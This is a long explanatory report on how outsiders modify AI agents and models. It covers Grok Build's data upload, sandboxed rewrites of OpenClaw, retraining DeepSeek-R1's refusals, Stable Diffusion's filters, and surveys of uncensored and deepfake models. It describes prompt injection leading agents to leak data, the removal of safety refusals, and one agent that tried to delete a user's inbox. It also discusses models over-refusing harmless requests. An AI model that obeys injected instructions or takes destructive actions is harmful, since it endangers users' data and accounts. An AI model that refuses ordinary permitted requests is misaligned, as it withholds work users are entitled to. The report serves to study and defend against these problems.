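Codex users wanted text that the server would not send them, but the problem raised in July 2026 by Grok Build, the coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, was that its client was sending large amounts of data out. In a test on a 12 GB repository, the client exchanged about 192 KB with the model and sent 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 28,000 times as much.

Everything the model needed in this test fitted into 192 KB, so using a remote model does not by itself explain the upload. The upload's size doesn't show exactly how much of the repository it contained, because a program can compress files or leave some out.

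xAI switched the upload off from its servers. This was a quick remedy, since a change on the server can take effect without each user installing a new version. It also meant that the company controlled from a distance whether a program on the user's machine sent the data. Users who could see only that the traffic had stopped had no assurance that xAI would not switch it on again.

xAI then published the source code under a licence that allows forks, while refusing contributions from outsiders. With the code, a programmer can find out which files the client collects, where it sends them, what triggers an upload and whether the server can turn the feature back on. Measurements of network traffic can't settle all of these questions. A test that finds no upload shows only that none took place under those conditions, while the code may contain an upload that starts under others.

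A company could build the ready-made copy of its program from code that differs from what it published, so someone who installs that copy can't rely on reading the published code. Users can avoid this problem by compiling the published source themselves. Some projects also offer reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare it with the official download.

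A fork can block the upload more reliably than xAI's switch did, because if its developers delete the code that gathers and sends the files, the server cannot turn the upload back on. xAI does not take outside contributions, so they could not get this change into the official version and would have to keep their fork up to date themselves. The fork would also still send the model the 192 KB. It can ask before sending a file or block certain folders, but an agent that uses xAI's models has to send them something, and a small file of passwords would fit in 192 KB.

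Published client code also can't show what happened to data after it was uploaded, including whether xAI deleted the stored files, who had access to them, or whether anyone used them to train a model. A promise to delete the files could be sincere, but users would need evidence from the servers, such as an independent audit, to confirm that it was kept. Removing the upload code from a fork prevents future uploads but doesn't protect files that were already uploaded.

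### What the server still controls

A fork controls what the client shows, stores and sends, but not what the server withholds or what the company later does with data it has received. A fork can protect a file by never sending it, whatever the server's owner intends. If the server withholds text, the fork can request it or arrange the work so that it isn't needed, but it can't force the server to supply it.

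The server can also limit a fork's control over outgoing data by withholding a service unless the fork sends that data. In Codex, for example, a fork could block the unreadable encrypted messages sent to a subagent, but the subagent would then have no task. If OpenAI stopped accepting the older protocol and readable instructions, users who wanted OpenAI's own delegation tools would have to let the fork forward the ciphertext.

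Vendors can further limit what forks can change by running more of the agent themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs agents for customers using the Codex harness, the program around the model that manages its tools, its memory of the task and its subagents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes the service as "fully managed by OpenAI", though built on an open-source foundation. Customers can read the harness's public code but can't replace the copy OpenAI runs for them. They can still run the open-source client themselves, but then they have to provide the computers and keep long jobs running.

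## What happens when outsiders add safeguards that the original lacked?

Users of Claude Code and Codex wanted back information that a company had removed. Critics of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, objected instead that it had wide access to the user's computer and that its main safeguards were off by default. In early 2026, outsiders began releasing more restrictive alternatives. A year earlier, others had started retraining DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to change what it would refuse.

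### OpenClaw and its optional sandbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read and write files, send emails, browse the web and run commands. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and later renamed it twice. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it had over 85,000 GitHub stars and 11,500 forks after about a week of sudden popularity.

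The same access made OpenClaw dangerous. TechTarget mentions supply chain attacks and an agent that tried to delete an entire email inbox. *From OpenClaw to NemoClaw*, a blog post by seongokryu, describes malware that collected browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. OpenClaw had the user's full privileges, so anything it ran could read whatever the user could. An attacker may not need malware. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text.

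OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), dated 9 January, describes how users could already run the agent's tools in Docker containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files and, in this case, no network connection by default. But users had to turn the containers on, and otherwise the tools ran directly on the computer. NanoClaw, the best-known restrictive alternative, appeared three weeks later, on 31 January. It made containers, which OpenClaw had offered as an option, the normal way to run a personal agent.

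### Three ways to confine a personal agent

Gavriel Cohen, NanoClaw's creator, disliked that software nobody could fully read had access to so much private information. In NanoClaw, each agent runs in its own container and sees only the folders that the user shares with it. VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* reports Cohen's view that lists of forbidden commands are fragile, because an agent running directly on the computer will always have some way around them. Cohen argues that if a prompt injection succeeds in NanoClaw, the damage stays within the agent's container and its messaging channel.

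NanoClaw also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent. According to its website, a separate vault program holds the keys by default, so the agent can use a service without having the key. Software Engineering Daily's *NanoClaw* (2026) adds that a person must approve sensitive actions.

Ordinary containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape. In March 2026, Docker announced that NanoClaw could also run in its micro virtual machines. Each has its own operating-system core, which makes escape harder.

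IronClaw, from the company NEAR AI, divides the agent more finely by running each untrusted tool in its own sandbox. The sandboxes are built with WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation. A tool can contact a website only through the host program. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* explains that the host checks the address against a list of approved sites, scans the request for leaked secrets, adds the necessary key and sends the request. It then scans the reply before passing it to the tool. A malicious calendar tool could therefore use the calendar service but could not copy the key or send the user's appointments to an unapproved site.

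NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole of OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, and applies a written policy before the agent starts. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write only to certain folders and contact only listed sites. If it tries to reach another site, OpenShell blocks the connection and refers the request to the operator. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) explains that NemoClaw also removes compilers and some network tools from the sandbox and prevents the agent from changing its own OpenClaw configuration.

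| Project | Relation to OpenClaw | What it confines | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | Rewrite | Each agent, in a container | Unrestricted, according to ToolBrain's *IronClaw Review* |
| IronClaw | Rewrite | Each untrusted tool, in a WebAssembly sandbox | Approved sites only |
| NemoClaw | Wrapper | The whole OpenClaw agent | Listed sites; the operator decides on others |

Containers, password vaults and lists of approved sites can't fully protect what the user deliberately hands over. An assistant that answers email needs to read the inbox and send messages, so a prompt injection could make it forward a private message even from inside a perfectly secure container. Keeping the email password in a vault wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can still use the account. Approved sites can also be used to leak data. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security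 Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub and Telegram among the services allowed from the start, and an agent could post stolen text to either. Human approval protects better against such leaks, provided the person reads the request before approving it.

OpenClaw's developers make a related criticism of wrappers. They point out that putting an entire agent in a virtual machine protects the computer around it but does not separate the agent's parts from each other. If commands run in the same virtual machine that holds the keys, a malicious command can still reach the keys. This is a good argument for separating the two, as IronClaw and NanoClaw do by default and OpenClaw can do if the user configures it. It's a weaker argument against NemoClaw, since a user who would otherwise run OpenClaw without a wrapper is still better off with one.

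### Rewrites and a wrapper

NanoClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw are not forks of OpenClaw, though press reports often call them that. Cohen told Koetsier, in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*, that the first working NanoClaw had about 500 lines of code. OpenClaw had 400,000 or more. NEAR AI describes IronClaw as a "Rust reimplementation inspired by OpenClaw", whereas OpenClaw is written in TypeScript. NemoClaw doesn't change OpenClaw's code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* describes a single command that installs OpenClaw together with OpenShell.

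Cohen had a security reason for starting again. People trust large open-source projects partly because many others have read the code over many years, but OpenClaw's contributors had produced hundreds of thousands of lines in weeks, and a fork would have inherited all of them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw but liked that NanoClaw's core was only about 4,000 lines, few enough for one person to understand (quoted in Willison, 2026).

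Because NanoClaw is a rewrite, its developers had to rebuild each OpenClaw feature they wanted, and they don't automatically get OpenClaw's later security fixes. OpenClaw had published 647 security advisories by 27 August 2026, partly because so many people were looking for flaws. Some of those flaws would not exist in a much smaller program. NemoClaw's users get OpenClaw's features and fixes, as well as any undiscovered flaws.

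NanoClaw's developers want people to fork it. They keep the core small and publish extra features as "skills", instructions that a coding agent follows to change the user's copy. A person who wants Gmail adds the Gmail skill, and that code isn't added to anyone else's copy. The number of NanoClaw forks is therefore an especially poor guide to how many rival projects exist.

### How many people chose the safer versions

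VentureBeat reported that NanoClaw gained 7,000 stars in a little over a week. When each rewrite was a week old, the tracking site SourcePulse recorded 5,659 stars for NanoClaw (*nanoclaw by gavrielc*) and 938 for IronClaw (*ironclaw by nearai*).

In March, Docker put NanoClaw at over 20,000 stars and 100,000 downloads. Nobile's *NanoClaw* (2026) reports more than 29,000 stars and 250,000 downloads by 11 June. Stars grew much more slowly after the first two months, though downloads more than doubled. Later figures for IronClaw are less reliable. ToolBrain gives about 4,800 stars and FRQNCY's *IronClaw (NearAI)* gives about 8,500, both without a date.

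OpenClaw had far more stars than NanoClaw throughout. It had 196,000 by mid-February (Willison, 2026), less than three months after its first recorded change. NanoClaw had 29,000 in June, about 15% of OpenClaw's February total, and OpenClaw had gained many more by then. Still, 29,000 is a lot for a project whose main attraction is that it restricts the agent, and it is over a thousand times the count for the patch that restored Claude Code's file names. Not all of this interest was in safety, since NanoClaw is a complete product with other attractions, such as its small size.

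Star counts can't measure NemoClaw's effect in the same way, because everyone who runs it also runs OpenClaw. They also can't measure the effect of protection that organisations build for themselves. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* describes how the university gives each user a sandboxed OpenClaw workspace without forking the project. Any survey would count these people as OpenClaw users, although they have a safeguard that most others lack.

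### OpenClaw's response

OpenClaw's developers added much stronger isolation during 2026, but left it optional. By May, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, users could run the tools in a local container, on a remote machine or in NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenClaw also blocked certain folders from being shared with the container, including the usual locations of SSH keys and cloud passwords. One default had become looser. In January, each sandboxed session got a new container, but by May all of an agent's sessions shared one.

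The largest update, OpenClaw 2.0, followed on 30 August. Rudolph's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026) describes it mainly as an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and mentions security only in a list of the areas it touched. The release did include a safeguard that is on by default. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer stops any setup that would open OpenClaw to a network without a login.

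OpenClaw's main default did not change. In September, commands still ran directly on the user's computer without a prompt, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The developers' overview, last checked against the code on 27 August, also lists sandboxing and approvals as off by default. A VentureBeat comparison, summarised in dsebastien's *NanoClaw*, also found that users had to opt in, although they could now configure OpenClaw to work much like NanoClaw.

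OpenClaw's developers defend the default on the grounds that the product is a personal assistant for one trusted person. They tell individual users that "the defaults are tuned for you and none of this requires action". They have a point, since an agent in a container with no network and none of the user's files can't do most of what people install it for. But the main problem is prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions come from whoever wrote the email or web page, not from the user. An assistant that reads its owner's mail will read text from strangers every day.

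OpenClaw's developers credit only one of the three rivals, NemoClaw. Their security overview names it as a hardened version of OpenClaw and thanks contributors from NVIDIA and the Chinese company Tencent. The overview does not mention NanoClaw or IronClaw, and compares OpenClaw at length with a different competitor, Hermes Agent. NVIDIA also contributes code to improve OpenClaw's isolation, and Steinberger endorsed NemoClaw in its launch announcement, as The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* reports. OpenClaw's developers still keep some distance, now offering OpenShell as one of several sandboxes and noting that OpenClaw "does not need to be wrapped in one".

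NanoClaw may still have influenced OpenClaw's later work, since a popular rival that advertises its containers gives a developer a reason to improve its own. But OpenClaw had a sandbox before NanoClaw existed, and demand from businesses would explain the later work equally well. The clearest example of an outside safeguard reaching OpenClaw came from NVIDIA, which took part as a partner.

### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

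A container can limit what an agent does with a model's answers, but changing the answers usually means retraining the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, under a licence that allows retraining. Outsiders worked on two problems with R1. It avoided many political subjects or gave official Chinese positions on them, and researchers found it easy to get harmful answers from it.

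In *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), the search company Perplexity describes how experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then collected 40,000 questions on them in several languages, paired them with factual answers and trained R1 on the result. On a test of more than 1,000 questions, the new model, R1 1776, rarely evaded the subject, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed close to the original's. This is a case of removal, since Perplexity took out a trained refusal and did not set out to add any.

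The change also held up less well than Perplexity's tests suggested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The model answered freely at full precision, but compressing it to use less memory brought back some of the political refusals. Many people run compressed copies, so a test of the original file may not describe the model they use. Compression could presumably also undo part of an added safeguard.

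Microsoft trained R1 both to answer questions on blocked subjects and to behave more safely. The model card for the resulting model, MAI-DS-R1 (2025), describes training on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked subjects and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour from Tülu 3, a public collection. Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of questions on blocked subjects, about the same as R1 1776, and produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1. Its general ability remained close to R1's. These results, which come from Microsoft's tests of its own model, suggest that refusals on different subjects are at least partly separable, since a model can become more likely to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and less likely to help with a crime.

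RealSafe-R1 only added refusals. Zhang and colleagues (2025), mostly academics at Tsinghua University, gave R1 harmful requests along with an instruction to refuse them, and saved 15,000 examples of its reasoning and refusals. They then trained smaller models from the R1 family on these examples, leaving out the instruction so that the models would learn to refuse without it. For the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, harmfulness scores fell by more than half under two automated methods of getting round refusals. Reasoning ability stayed about the same, but the models became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

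The source of the examples probably matters. Because R1 wrote them, they resemble what the models already produce, so training on them should disturb other abilities less. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a different reasoning model on short, direct refusals. It became much safer but lost a good deal of accuracy on reasoning problems. Training on examples that included reasoning reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. The harm to a model's other abilities therefore depends heavily on how refusals are added. The three R1 projects used different tests, so their results do not show which method is best.

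Download counts would also be a poor way to compare the three models. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who use R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 use it through a company that hosts it. One download by such a company can serve thousands of people. RealSafe-R1's smaller models can run on a personal machine, where a download is more likely to represent one user, or none if the person never runs the model.

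### Who adds safeguards, and who installs them

Companies did most of this work, and they usually had something to sell. NanoClaw began as one programmer's project, but its maintainers have since formed a company and raised $12 million. IronClaw's setup includes a NEAR AI account, and NemoClaw's list of approved services includes NVIDIA's own. The Information reports that Perplexity and the startup Genspark offer their own versions of OpenClaw, and that Genspark runs the agent on a rented cloud computer so that any damage stays there. RealSafe-R1 is the main academic example. Companies can fund careful engineering, but they have more reason to build safeguards that customers will pay for.

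People who install a safer agent are probably not the ones who need it most. NanoClaw requires Docker and some familiarity with programming tools, and IronClaw requires a database server. Someone who can set these up, and who knows to worry about prompt injection, could also have turned on OpenClaw's own sandbox. OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easier, so more beginners may now be running the agent with its sandbox off.

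Organisations can close some of this gap, because an administrator can choose a safeguard for people who have never heard of it. Home users have no administrator, so they get whatever the developer chose. Staff at the United Nations University, for example, got containers without having to learn about them. OpenAI likewise uses sandboxes and automatic review for the persistent agents it runs internally.

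A container protects the person who installs it, so a well-informed user has good reason to want one. A model retrained to refuse harmful requests, such as RealSafe-R1, mostly protects other people from the user, and someone who wants help with a crime can instead download the original R1 or one of the many derivatives with fewer refusals. RealSafe-R1 is still useful to a business or school that offers a chatbot to the public, because the operator can choose the model for its users and keep the weights on its own servers.

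## What happens when users remove safeguards from released models?

Users have published thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, whereas RealSafe-R1 added refusals to such a model. An early case of removal is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer tried two different safeguards within four months.

### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI, a London company, released it to the public in August 2022 with weights that anyone could download. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes an "AI-based Safety Classifier" that came with the software and was on by default. This separate program checked each finished picture and returned a black image if it detected sexual content. The company wrote that the filter would remove outputs that "may not be desired by the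 model user", and that users could readily adjust it. Such a filter protects people from pictures they didn't ask for, but it does little to stop someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate.

Volunteers soon built interfaces that made Stable Diffusion easier to use, and popular ones left the filter out. Some people ran the model without the filter for reasons other than making sexual images. The developers of InvokeAI, an interface that kept the filter as an option, warned that it needed 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the model's 3.4 GB. They said the filter would not run on cards with less than 6 GB and added about a second to each picture.

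The filter also made mistakes. In the tests in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), it blacked out 4,620 pictures, 1.76% of the total. Some of these were false alarms, including pictures for the term "system clock", while some sexual pictures got through. Other researchers had already found that the filter ignored violence and gore.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that Stable Diffusion's filter was not a substantial barrier to misuse, because anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable it. They contrast it with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had released four months earlier and kept on its own servers. OpenAI blocked some requests, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts, and users could not change these safeguards. Researchers did get DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual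 images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake sexual images of particular people.

OpenAI had filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on a loosely filtered collection of web images that included a lot of pornography and some child abuse material. Stable Diffusion could therefore already generate explicit images, and switching off its filter let users see them.

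### Filtering the training data instead

Stability AI removed adult content from the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. It used a filter from LAION, the organisation that had compiled the pictures. If a model has never learned to draw something, a user can't make it do so by deleting a program that checks finished pictures.

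Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to protect children. A model that has learned from both pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine them, and he argued that an open model could not include both. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his summary: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." (NSFW, "not safe for work", is a common label for explicit material.)

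Many users objected anyway. Fortune (2022) reported accusations of censorship, and the moderator of one online group argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Some of the anger was about a different change. Version 2.0 was worse at imitating particular artists and drawing celebrities, and Creative Bloq quotes a user who believed Stability AI had removed most of the high-quality pictures. Mostaque replied that the company had not removed artists' work. It had replaced the part of the model that interprets the written description, and the new part was trained on data with far fewer artists and celebrities.

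Version 2.0 also came without the old output filter enabled. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, a user who ran a Twitter bot asked how to restore the filter as a second check on pictures the bot would post publicly. The user was told that the new model might not need one.

On 7 December, Stability AI released version 2.1 with looser filtering. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the earlier filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote. It trained version 2.0 further on data selected with the new filter, which discarded fewer harmless pictures by mistake but still removed adult content. The release gave users who had complained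 about badly drawn people much of what they wanted, but did not satisfy those who wanted pornography.

Filtering the data made misuse harder without preventing it. Mostaque told critics that they could train the model further on sexual pictures themselves, and said that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it. Stability AI also could not recall the earlier versions. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that newer versions made harmful content much harder to create, but that other applications still included an older one. In a case study published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn found that dark-web communities still mostly used derivatives of first-generation Stable Diffusion to make child abuse images.

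The first generation also remained popular overall, presumably mostly for ordinary purposes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Among models added in the year to August 2025, a new copy of one first-generation version had 2.4% of downloads, second only to DeepSeek-R1.

Stability AI reports that it worked with a UK law enforcement unit before releasing a later model, Stable Diffusion 3, and that the testers could not generate any child abuse images. This is useful evidence about the model as released, but it can't show what the model would produce after outsiders retrained it.

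### Image models for prohibited uses

Users can also train an image model to draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 such models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a more capable family of open image models, came out.

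These models add a person's likeness without necessarily removing safeguards, so the figure is not a count of disabled safeguards. But they help people get around the filters that make it harder to create sexual or other fake images of real people on closed services.

The count of 34,439 models relied on the tag "Celebrity", but not everyone depicted was famous; one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 models depicted women. It is unclear how many of the 34,439 models people wanted for sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

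Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one model each, while one had shared 975. Tips on the site totaled only about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so most uploaders either made money from the models some other way or weren't doing it for money.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, made a broader count on eight sites, with data to 31 May 2026. They found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised a use that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. About 76% advertised sexual content and 38% infringed intellectual property, with some models in both groups. Twelve of the 23,947 had over a million downloads each.

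That definition includes many models that are not dangerous, such as one for drawing a studio's cartoon characters, or one for legal adult images if any of the sites restricts such images. Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately.

Only 935 of the models Wang and colleagues collected depicted real people, far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford had found. The counts differ partly because Wang and colleagues searched for keywords, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with one tag. Civitai had also tightened its rules in April 2025. Even so, 12% of the models in the newer count were still accessible after their original host had banned them.

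### Counting language models without refusals

A language model's main safeguard is usually its trained refusals, which people can undo cheaply once the weights are public. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) surveyed the altered models on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads. Download figures were missing for 837 of these repositories, so the true total is somewhat higher.

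A few accounts received most of the tracked downloads, with 60.6% going to the top five and 85.8% to the top 20. (Sokhansanj's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, but that would be about 65 accounts, whose share must be higher than the top 20's 85.8%.) The most active account hosted 18.5% of the repositories and received 21.5% of the downloads.

Several of the largest accounts specialise in converting models, including other people's, into formats that run on ordinary computers, so this concentration does not mean that five people altered most of the models. Nearly half of the repositories held compressed versions. One altered model can therefore appear several times in the count, and the number of distinct alterations must be well below 8,608. The compressed versions drew only about 10% of the downloads.

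Sokhansanj found the models by searching their names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". A roleplay model may still have its safeguards, since someone could train a model to play characters in a fantasy story and leave all its refusals in place. The search would also miss altered models whose uploaders described them in other words. It is not known how many models the search wrongly included or how many it missed.

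The download total is even harder to interpret. Hugging Face counts every download, so someone who runs a model on a fresh rented server each day may add to the total each day. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software repeatedly loads some old models without anyone really using them. They corrected for repeat downloads by counting each user at most once a day per model, but Sokhansanj had only the public totals.

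Even taken at face value, 43.1 million downloads is not many for Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million by itself. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. Altered models are easy to find, but they account for a small part of what people do with open weights.

Download counts could miss many people who use an altered model through a website. Sokhansanj thought this was unlikely to matter much, after finding only one altered model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. But a website built for erotic chat could run an altered model on its own servers, and that model would not appear on OpenRouter.

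### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether the altered models behave differently, comparing 20 modified models with five unmodified ones, all small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware. DeepSeek-R1 drafted unsafe requests, which Sokhansanj edited down to 50. Nearly all were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers. In a check of 300 answers, its verdict on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in all but one case.

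On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Partial answers counted as compliance. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the modifications had not broken the models. Model size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

The gap is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but the 80% needs careful interpretation because nearly half of the requests test compliance with rules that apply in China. One is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another is for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Most readers outside China would not consider it unsafe to answer these requests, and Perplexity retrained R1 specifically to answer such questions.

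More worryingly, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, rose from almost nothing to over 75%. That category contained only three requests, so the exact figure means little, but the model clearly lost a safeguard, since it went from refusing nearly every time to usually helping. Compliance rose least on requests for biased or discriminatory content, perhaps because the people who alter models care less about removing those refusals.

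Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family over the most downloaded ones, so 80% is not the compliance rate a typical downloader would get. The unmodified group had only five models. One of DeepSeek's smaller models complied with 39% of the requests, and the other four averaged about 14%.

A model that complies may still give a bad answer, such as malware that doesn't run. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, so the original model's ability limits what the altered version can do. In Sokhansanj's survey, the most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which suits a good home computer but is far smaller than the full R1.

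### Growth since the 2025 survey

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method by late May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable with Sokhansanj's 8,608, which covered several methods and included the role-play models.

The tenfold increase probably overstates the growth in demand. Altering a model used to require an expert, but by 2026 it no longer did, so each upload represents less effort than in 2024. Many uploads may also have almost no users. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fewer than 200 downloads made up over half of the 1.88 million models then on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of all downloads. The increase is compatible with Sokhansanj's finding that growth slowed during 2025, since two figures two years apart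 can't show when the uploads appeared.

The models that people alter have improved in the meantime. In May, NPR cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. An altered copy of a leading open model could therefore be much more useful, for good or bad purposes, than most of those Sokhansanj tested, though far fewer people have the hardware to run one.

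### Why people want models without refusals

Ordinary users often complain that models refuse harmless requests. A novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a nurse may need to know which doses of a drug are fatal. Training a model to refuse more tends to make this problem worse, as RealSafe-R1's developers found. After several requests like these are refused, a user may prefer a model that never refuses to one whose refusals are mostly correct.

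Some professionals need answers that safeguards block. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the US government-supported counterterrorism research centre NCITE, said police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Closed models can serve some of these users through special access programmes, but an open model also lets them keep sensitive material on their own computers.

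Another common purpose is fiction and role-play, much of it erotic. Adults can legally write and read such stories in many countries, but large AI companies have often restricted them, so many people who want them look for models without refusals. Sokhansanj therefore had an understandable reason to include "roleplay" in the search, though it makes the count less precise.

Other people object to companies deciding what a model may discuss. The developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR that leaving this to a "very small set of entities" creates a stifling intellectual climate. The developer also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. This worry has some basis, since companies do keep less restricted models for themselves and for customers they have vetted. The argument is stronger for letting people discuss politics,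 history or sex than for helping a stranger write a phishing email.

In principle, users could remove unwanted refusals and keep the ones that prevent harm, as Microsoft's version of R1 showed. But Microsoft needed a large set of training examples to do this, and volunteers usually remove refusals indiscriminately because that takes much less work. As a result, a person who only wants to write a violent novel may download a model that will also help with fraud.

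Nobody knows how many people have each of these reasons. The models run on users' own computers, even without an internet connection, so the original developer can't see what anyone asks. Download counts don't show why people want a model, because a novelist and a scammer may download the same file.

### What criminals have done with them

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for criminal uses of language models that lack safeguards. They started with known uncensored models and training data, then traced the models derived from them. This approach can find a model even if its description doesn't mention the missing refusals. The researchers identified 11,598 models as uncensored and confirmed this for all 84 that they checked.

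That total includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded of them, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without any. Those downloads are not evidence that people wanted to remove a safeguard, since programmers commonly use such models as a starting point for their own.

Lin and colleagues found uncensored models used in 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications on GitHub. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The main uses on the forums were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. One website reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

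The researchers group these uses as cybercrime, but the uses vary widely in seriousness. Erotic role-play between adult characters may break a hosting site's rules without breaking any law, and most of the GitHub applications only offered uncensored chat. But some of the role-play involved children, which is far more serious. The 32 forum listings are few compared with millions of downloads, although a criminal who uses a model privately has no reason to advertise it.

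NPR describes individual cases. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. These cases show that people with harmful aims seek out such models, but not that the models helped anyone commit an attack or fraud they could not have managed otherwise. Criminals have also used mainstream chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

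Hunter worried more about altered models encouraging users than about the information they provided. In demonstrations, some altered models responded to a bomb plan with cheerful praise. A search engine might give a lonely and angry person similar facts, but it would not praise the plan. This difference seems real, though the evidence so far comes from demonstrations and not from the histories of actual attackers.

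### The harm from image models

The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models. Fake sexual pictures harm an identifiable person as soon as someone shares them, and the pictures are evidence of that harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports of child exploitation involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests linked to an international group that shared AI-generated abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such material, discovered over 260 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. The 2024 number must have been very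 small, but the increase still shows how quickly abusers adopted video generators.

These figures cover more than models with safeguards removed. The American reports include written guides to grooming children, and some of the pictures may have come from closed services. The number of reports also rises when companies search harder. But the dark-web communities that Thorn studied mostly used retrained open models, so those models account for a serious part of the problem. In their 2026 count, Wang and colleagues also placed 1,105 models in a category for sexual content involving minors.

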